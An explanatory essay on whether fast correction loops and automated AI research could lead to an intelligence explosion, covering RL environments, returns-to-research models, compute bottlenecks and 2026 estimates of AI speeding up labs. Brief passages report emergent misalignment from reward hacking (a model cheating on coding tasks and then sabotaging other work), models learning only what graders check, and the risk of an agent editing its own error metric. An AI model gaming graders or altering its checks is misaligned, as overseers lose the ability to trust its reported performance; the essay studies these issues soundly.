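Later work found the same effect in other settings. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with harmful medical advice and in models with as few as half a billion weights. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that a model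 that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to sabotage other work. A correction loop with a flawed reward may therefore make a model behave worse on other tasks too.

These experiments show that a few thousand similar examples can affect almost everything a model does, but they concern dispositions more than abilities. A language model's original training data includes plenty of text by and about hostile characters, so further training only has to make hostile behaviour more likely. Making a behaviour more likely can't make a model good at contract law if it hasn't learned the law. This is probably why a broad change in behaviour is easier to produce than a broad gain in ability.

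### Repairs made one at a time

If abilities transfer poorly, developers may have to build general capability piece by piece. Some companies already sell simulated workplaces, which developers call RL environments, for AI models to practise in. One is Mechanize, a startup whose stated aim is to enable the full automation of the economy. According to Epoch AI, an environment defines the actions a model can take and their results. Each task comes with instructions and a grader. In a simple example, the environment is a collection of program files, the task is to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests on the result.

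According to Mechanize's account, summarised in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an engineer takes one failure observed in a leading model and spends a week building an environment to fix it. Engineers mostly work alone and are responsible for a task from start to finish, with colleagues reviewing the result, according to a description of jobs at the company. Engineers have to anticipate which parts of a program the model will overlook and where it will take shortcuts that a careful person wouldn't.

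This method corrects each error by giving the model a place to practise instead of the right answer. Microsoft (2026) uses a similar method in its Echoverse project, building "narrow worlds" around an interaction that a model keeps getting wrong. The live web can't supply enough practice of this kind because a real shop, unlike a simulated one, can't be reset after every failed purchase.

Reed takes the week-per-failure account as a sign that progress comes from many separate patches, which would mean that a model becomes more general only as developers add more of them. He accepts, though, that RL may generalise better than the account implies. The alternative is that practice in enough different environments teaches skills that also work in new ones, such as checking one's work or finding out what an unfamiliar tool does.

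There is evidence that patches can at least be combined. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *TRACE* builds an artificial environment for each ability a model lacks and trains a separate small set of added weights in it. When the model is in use, another component selects which set to apply. The sets stay separate, so one patch can't overwrite another. Combining several sets gave the best results on two benchmarks, one in customer service. Even a single set did better on the customer-service benchmark than RL on the benchmark's own tasks, so training on one missing skill helped with a larger task that required it.

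Park and colleagues trained each model on their four settings in turn, putting all the repairs into the same weights, and performance improved across the settings. The models sometimes got worse on earlier settings, but replay prevented most of those losses. Four repairs are far fewer than thousands, though, and a model with more repairs would have more to forget.

### Small effects on many tasks

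Even weak transfer could matter more than the repairs themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and one repair raises the score on its own task by 10 points and changes every other score by t points. The average change over all the tasks is

(10 + 999t) / 1,000.

If t is 0, the average rises by 0.01 points, and raising it by 10 points takes 1,000 repairs. If t is 1, which matches the one-tenth transfer in the study by Park and colleagues, the average rises by about 1 point, and 99% of that improvement comes from transfer. If t is −0.01, losses on other tasks almost exactly cancel the gain from the repair.

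Most of the 1,000 tasks would be less alike than the four settings in that study, so a value of 1 is surely too high. But the difference between a useful repair and a useless one could be far too small for these experiments to detect. To distinguish a 1-point gain from chance at the usual 95% level, researchers would need roughly 19,000 questions for each version of the model if scores were near 50%. They could use fewer by giving both versions the same questions. Tan and colleagues' tests of code, science and logic had no more than 200 questions.

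### An experiment on variety

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one field, so they can't show what happens when training covers hundreds. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread through a model during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

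Training in more varied environments plausibly favors general strategies over narrow tricks. As a simplified case, suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, divided equally among its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one can earn a reward in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 100. A strategy that works everywhere can earn a reward in all 100,000 attempts either way.

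But a strategy that works everywhere isn't necessarily a useful skill. The researchers give the example of seeking reward. A model might learn to work out what each grader checks and do only that. It would then score well in new environments with similar graders, and an observer could mistake this for broad ability.

To choose between the two readings, a developer could train three copies of one model with the same computing power and number of attempts, the first in 10 kinds of environment, the second in 100 and the third in 1,000. The developer would then test all three on kinds of task that none had practised. If general growth is a sum of patches, the copies should score about the same. If variety teaches skills that carry over, scores should rise from the first copy to the third.

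The new tasks would have to differ in substance from the practised ones, and people would have to judge some of the results, so that a model couldn't succeed just by tailoring its answers to an automatic grader. The developer should also check how much of any gain came from elicitation, that is, from drawing out abilities the model already had.

A second measurement would be how much practice each copy needs to learn one of the new tasks. Even if all three started with the same score, the copy with the most varied training might learn faster. That would be general capability in Chollet's sense, and each later repair would take less practice. If the thousandth repair takes as much practice as the tenth, the sum-of-patches reading becomes much more plausible.

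The published studies are a poor substitute for this experiment because most used small open models. The controlled runs in *Breaking Barriers* used models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and Park and colleagues tested transfer in models with up to 14 billion. Larger models might learn more of what different tasks have in common, but the evidence on size is mixed. The 8-billion-weight version of LegalOne gained the most on competition mathematics and the middle-sized version gained the least, but the models that got worse at logic puzzles after mathematics training were among the larger ones.

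The leading companies train much larger models on a far wider range of tasks, and they rarely publish a full list of those tasks. When a new model improves at accounting, an outsider can't tell whether the improvement carried over from other training or came from training on many accounting tasks. The small studies are reasonable evidence that training in one field doesn't reliably improve distant ones, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of training in many fields at once.

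## The argument from fast local learning to an intelligence explosion

A person who watches the shop's error rate fall from 15 to 2 in 100 in a week might conclude that an intelligence explosion is near. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Correction loops improve narrow tasks fast.
2. Developers can run such loops on any task that matters.
3. The gains add up to general capability.
4. AI research is one of those tasks, so the loop speeds itself up.
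5. The speed-up outruns diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

Correction loops quickly improve performance on narrow tasks when answers are easy to check and the task is stable. It is much less certain that these gains add up to general capability.

One serious case for an explosion needs only the last two premises. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI systems can already do every task in AI research and ask what would happen if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Their argument doesn't depend on how the systems became so capable, so evidence that correction loops work badly for contract law doesn't refute it.

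### Why a fast loop need not speed up

A loop that removes a constant share of the remaining errors in each period obeys

dE/dt = −kE

where E is the error rate and k is a constant that sets the speed. The solution is E = E₀e^(−kt), so the error rate halves every 0.69/k. For the shop, k is about 2 per week and the error rate halves every 2.4 days. If the staff doubled k, it would halve every 1.2 days. The loop would then be twice as fast, but each halving would still take as long as the one before.

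The loop would accelerate by itself only if a fall in E raised k. That doesn't happen in the shop, because a program that gets better at sorting messages doesn't get better at correcting logs. Even a constant k is an optimistic assumption, because on a task with a long tail of rare errors, each halving of E takes longer than the last.

The choice of measure can make such a loop look explosive. The shop's program went from one error in about 7 messages to one in 50, and another week at the same rate would make it one in 375. If the program became perfect, the number of messages between errors would be infinite, but the program would still only sort messages. Ord (2026) makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* using the time between failures, which can rise to infinity by a certain date just because reliability on some narrow task has reached 100%.

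The benefit of removing errors also levels off. The computer scientist Edward Felten showed this with a simple model in a 2018 post on Freedom to Tinker. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one is worth W, the average value of a decision is

R − E(R − W).

Whatever R and W are, cutting the shop's errors from 15 to 2 in 100 brings 87% of the gain from a perfect program, so all later improvements can add only the other 13%. Felten also assumes that people do the task until the AI system makes fewer errors than they do. Over a long period, the value therefore rises in a single step, staying flat before a short, steep increase and nearly flat after it. On this model, loops that mastered a thousand separate tasks would produce a thousand steps, which could add up to a great deal of value without runaway growth.

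Felten mentions two reasons why the outcome may be somewhat better than this. A better solution to one task may help with others, and people may use more of a service once it improves.

The model also fits some tasks badly. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. With an error rate of 2% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. At 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1% about 90%, so removing the last errors adds most of the value. Other tasks have no right answer at which the value could level off. The cost of training an AI system, for example, can keep falling until it reaches physical limits. AI research has both features, so Felten's argument is much stronger for tasks like the shop's than for AI research.

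### Tasks with no errors to log

The shop can run its loop because its ordinary work produces the right answers as a by-product. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most jobs don't supply answers this way until somebody deploys an AI system in them. For example, people write plenty online about raising money from investors, but hardly anyone records doing it step by step. Reed compares learning from writing about a job to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Software is the main exception, because the code online is the work itself.

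Reed concludes that AI systems improving themselves in an isolated data centre would make more progress on their own tests than on the jobs those tests represent. He points out that even in software, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

One reply is that future systems will learn from far less data. Reed answers that this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Another is that developers can simulate the missing experience. Reed objects that they can't tell whether a simulated attempt succeeded at a job they don't yet understand. Some of the information also depends on customers' choices, which nobody knows in advance. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the other players make it useless within about five minutes of play.

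The most promising reply is that AI systems could learn on the job, as people do. A new employee rarely has a record of thousands of past attempts to study. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a method for learning this way without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

This seems to be the weakest part of Reed's case. Developers already have many kinds of practice environment, and models have recently become much better at unfamiliar games, although wins in games are easy to check. If a system could learn a job in a few weeks and pass what it had learned to every copy of itself, deployment would still be necessary but might not cause much delay. Reed expects superintelligence to come through slow and costly use in the real economy, so his case depends heavily on how much experience a system needs in each new job.

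Another reply is that learning only has to work for AI research at first, since automated researchers could then find better ways to learn everything else. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) defend a cautious version of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Eth and Davidson, as well as senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that AI agents can quickly test a change to an AI system and see whether it speeds up their own progress. They expect that progress in biology and some other fields may depend more on slow, noisy or expensive real-world experiments.

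The result could be an explosion in some abilities and not in others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the narrow capabilities that improve AI algorithms separately from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, so the narrow ones can accelerate while the broad ones lag behind. Reed's argument is a good reason to take that possibility seriously, but not a reason to think AI research itself can't accelerate.

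### When the task is AI research

AI research looks well suited to a correction loop. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) notes that research on making models more capable has clear measures of success, many of which a program can check. AI systems already do a growing share of this work at the leading companies. But the loop speeds itself up only if each round makes the system better at research, and a system that scores higher on a test may not be better at research.

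Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, expects much of the gain from AI self-improvement to be lost. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he says recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each new model brings bigger improvements than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three. He thinks AI systems will become central to building their successors, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

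Lambert's first reason is that the research AI systems can automate is too narrow. These systems are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, but says it never changed his own job.

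He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents side by side. Similar models tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to think of useful work for them. A researcher can benefit from three or four agents, but few people could come up with 300 tasks a day. Lambert illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on N workers, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

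1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

With p = 0.9, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before.

The third source of friction is money. Experiments at the largest scale cost so much that people will keep deciding who gets the computers, no matter how good the models become. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle than the other two.

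Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit only if p stays the same. If AI systems learned to do nine tenths of the remaining tenth, p would be 0.99 and the limit would rise from 10 to 100. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates how quickly p might rise, using METR's time horizons and task lengths. With each doubling of the horizon, AI systems would automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which would raise Amdahl's limit by a factor of 2.5.

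This estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, but length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. If the last tenth of AI research is mostly choosing what to work on, longer horizons may not automate it as quickly as the estimate implies.

The loop does seem lossy at present. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without additional people or computing power if each extra point on Epoch's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% but think it has been rising, so their result supports Lambert's description of today's loop more than his forecast.

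Lambert's forecast of linear progress is hard to test because the same progress can look linear on Epoch's scale and exponential on METR's. Eth and Davidson measure an AI system by how much research it can do, which avoids some of this ambiguity. An improvement "doubles" the software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

### A model of self-improvement

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI systems need only half as much computing power, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need 3 months for the six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18, so each doubling of the workforce takes longer than the last.

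If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doubling times shrink from 2 months to 1.5 and then to about 1.1. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The general version of the model has two equations:

A = C^r
dC/dt = A

Here A is the quality of the software and C is the total research effort so far. The second equation means that better software does more research per month. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of C.

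For A to double, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI systems now do research twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
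|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

All three systems double in quality in the first year, so an observer can't tell from that year's total gain whether an explosion has begun. The observer would need to compare at least two doublings.

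For a long time, a system whose progress is slowing can also stay ahead of one whose progress is speeding up. Eth and Davidson describe a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes 32 times as good in about ten months. A system with r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months would need nearly three years to improve as much.

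With r = 1, the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level, so the doubling time is constant. This is the shop's equation with the sign reversed. Lermen uses this simple model for automated AI research and argues that it predicts rapid exponential progress, but notes that it leaves out bottlenecks such as slow experiments, limited data and diminishing returns. Doubling times shrink only if r is greater than 1.

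### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson give a crude example for computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They warn that this figure is especially uncertain, partly because the number of programmers is a poor measure of research on algorithms.

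They give more weight to estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates, which leave out many improvements that developers make after the main training and much of the benefit of entirely new abilities. Accounting for each could double r, which brings their best guess to about 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion in that world at 30–60%, if people don't prevent it.

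The final range runs from half the critical value to twice it, so it hardly favours either outcome. It also depends as much on the adjustments as on the data, and the adjustments are informed guesses. The report makes a good case that an explosion is possible, because nobody has shown that r must be below 1, but it doesn't establish that one would happen.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval includes values below 1. They calculate that if the central values held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

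That calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that the speed of progress would less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it exactly doubled, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months instead of 17.

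The calculation is cautious in one respect, because full automation could make even the first doubling much shorter. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes 5 million tokens, the high end of their range, that is enough to do the work of 2 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The comparison assumes that AI systems as good as experts would need no more computing power to run than today's.

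Tadepalli objects to a different feature of these models. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

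On Tadepalli's main estimate, efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. The returns for capability are 3.45. Both are above 1, but both 95% intervals include values below 1 (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability). When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people still did most of the research.

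Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the model's draws. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

### Computers and time

We can't tell from any of these values of r whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 large experiments a month and its AI workforce grows tenfold. The new researchers might make almost as much progress with small, well-chosen experiments as they would with more computers. But if progress depends on the large experiments, most of the new researchers would be waiting for a turn.

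In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could go ahead without more computers. In a second model, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, almost no substitution is possible, and extra researchers may achieve little without more computers. The data on companies' computing power and wages are too limited to decide between the models.

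Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could manage with smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Plentiful AI labour could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and turn to methods that need less computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

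Chan and colleagues point out that reducing the computing power each experiment needs wouldn't be enough in Whitfill and Wu's second model. The same advances reduce the computing power needed for full-size training, so the largest systems would presumably grow, and experiments would have to grow with them. Some improvements also bring large gains only when computing power is plentiful. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one example, and researchers limited to small experiments might have missed its value. For the same reason, past estimates of r may attribute to researchers progress that more computers made possible.

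Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training altogether, so its result of 49% takes no account of this problem.

Training also delays progress, because AI systems can't use an improvement that requires a new model until that model is trained, and the longest runs now last three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut the training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But less of each gain would then go into making the models better, so progress would accelerate less.

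Ord doubts that this could continue for long. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so finite gains per round cannot produce infinite growth by a fixed date. Growth could still accelerate, for instance from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after. But the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that larger gains in one generation of AI systems need not make the next generation arrive sooner.

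Ord thinks a likely course is for progress to speed up while automation shortens each round, continue at a high but constant percentage rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. A society might find the first part as hard to cope with as a true runaway process. Several doublings in a row, each quicker than the last, would be consistent with either course.

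## How much AI speeds up AI research, and how soon people expect more

Past estimates of r come from a period when people did most AI research. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of this work their models do. The figures have risen quickly, but most don't measure how fast AI is improving.

### Work that AI systems lead or finish

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude studied how staff did this work, and separate copies of Claude graded AI's part in it from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude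 counts as leading at AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it alone.

Claude may overrate its own role, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the grades. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its data.

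Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much faster the research goes. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the rest could add much more than that, or very little.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and the report groups the estimates by how long the tasks would have taken a person. The estimates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may be the ones where agents do worst.

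In November, a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), updated the results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

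The time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long it takes to instruct and check it. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and writing instructions for an agent and checking its result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the task from scratch. At March's success rate, the task takes 2.8 hours on average, a saving of 6%. At October's rate, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. The saving grew almost fivefold when the success rate doubled. If instructions and checking took an hour, the agent would have saved no time in March.

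OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But these figures measure use and spending, and a company could double both without getting twice as much research.

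### Choosing what to try

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested this skill by taking difficult points from its own research sessions and asking whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

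If computing power limits research, a system that chooses better experiments also eases that limit. But Claude chose only the next step in work that people had already begun. A laboratory also has to decide which projects to start, and it may not find out for months whether it chose well.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found in August 2026 that leading agents still struggled with open-ended research. The researchers call this finding tentative and plan to test newer models on a larger sample. Because they are known for doubting that AI will improve itself explosively, they recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them. Their finding may be compatible with Anthropic's more favourable result, since an agent can be good at choosing the next step and still be unable to complete a whole project.

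### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a correction loop for AI research that is small enough to follow from start to finish. A coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, then runs the script for five minutes. If the edit makes the model better at predicting text it hasn't seen, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the agent undoes the edit and tries another.

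Saponati's *research loops and self-improvement* lists the parts of such a loop: the agent, a file of instructions, a memory of earlier attempts, and a body of code that the agent can change only in part. For example, the agent can't change the formula that measures the model's error, because altering it would otherwise be the easiest way to improve the score.

In about two days, Karpathy's agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. The changes also worked on a larger model, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round a few days later cut it by a further 8%, to 1.65 hours. The second gain was slightly smaller, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend. Shortly before the first round, Karpathy had cut the time by 27% by switching to different training data, more than both rounds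 combined.

If every round had matched the first, the training time would have halved every six rounds. That pace would be fast but constant, because the agent making the edits is a separate and far larger model, and improving the small model's training script doesn't make the agent better at research. The pace would increase only if the agent's discoveries went into training the next agent, which the leading companies are trying to do at much greater expense.

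### From faster staff to faster progress

Companies often report how much more code their staff produce. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half on work that the code depends on, such as deciding what to test. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could produce at most twice as much code of the same kind. If output rises tenfold, the researcher must be putting less thought into most of the extra code or using it for less important work. In a discussion of a model by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one commenter similarly reports that their team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

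Researchers who work faster also need computing power for their experiments. In August, new security rules at OpenAI cut the computing power going to one set of training experiments on its Astra model by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, so they seem to have had more experiments waiting than they had computers to run.

The size of this bottleneck is disputed. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with its model Mythos, but thought they would need roughly ten times that gain to double the overall pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research calls this far too pessimistic and guesses that speeding up all research labour fivefold would be enough. It also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the required speed-up is about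 eightfold. The last column of the table assumes that each doubling of labour speed multiplies progress by the same factor.

| Estimate from | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |

The fourfold figure is doubtful too, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

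METR later measured the overall pace more directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

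The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

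METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled from a rate of 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the rate without this extra help would have been 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.1.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers.

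Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. Its August risk report said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so describing the speedup as less than twofold was accurate but not very informative.

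The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that the released models alone could reflect one sudden jump, with no change in the underlying trend. The steeper trend is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

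Knowing that the pace has doubled still isn't enough to calculate r, which compares improvements in software with growth in total research effort. Suppose software quality used to double once a year and now doubles twice a year. If total effort, including AI systems' work, has also gone from one doubling a year to two, r has stayed at 1. If effort now doubles four times a year instead, r has fallen to 0.5, and progress will slow unless effort keeps growing at that rate. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much useful research people and AI systems did in total. The 26% and the 46% each describe part of that effort, and nobody has a reliable way to add the parts up.

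### What would count as acceleration

Toner and colleagues warned in January 2026 that existing benchmarks are not enough to track the automation of AI research. Much of the other evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues therefore think it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 kinds of measurement. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how they divide computing power between uses. They could also run randomised trials that compare people and AI systems on the same work. Another measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. A rising share might mean that AI systems are replacing researchers, but the share would also rise if chips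 became more expensive, so the paper recommends using several measures together.

Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting. Outsiders can already estimate headcounts and computing power from public sources.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues that the clearest sign of an acceleration would be an upward curve in benchmark results. In the spring of 2026, he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's assessment suggests that this had changed by the autumn, at least at Anthropic.

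An upward curve from a single task can be misleading. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up was 2.9 times in May 2025, 16.5 in November, 30 in February 2026 and 52 in April. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The doubling time shows no steady decline, even though the growth looks explosive on a chart with a linear scale. The speed-up doubled about every 2.4 months in the first interval, every 3.5 in the second and every 2.5 in the third.

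METR could look for self-acceleration by repeating its assessment in a year. If Anthropic's progress were still about twice the old rate, that would mean AI had given it a single large boost. If progress had reached four times the old rate without a matching increase in computers or staff, that would mean AI's improvements were speeding up further improvements. Either way, METR would need harder tests than today's.

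### How soon people expect more

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark relied on public evidence. On CORE-Bench, which asks AI systems to reproduce the results of research papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months.

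Models were weaker at PostTrainBench, where they have to fine-tune smaller models, much as Pioneer Agent does. The best scored 25–28% in April, while versions of the smaller models made by human researchers scored 51%.

Clark says that most progress in AI comes from enlarging a system that works, finding what breaks and fixing it. In May he thought that AI could already automate much of this engineering, and perhaps all of it, but couldn't yet invent radically new approaches. Even if it never learns to, he would still expect it to improve itself, but more slowly. Anthropic's next-step experiment supports part of his case, because it suggests that models can help choose experiments as well as run them.

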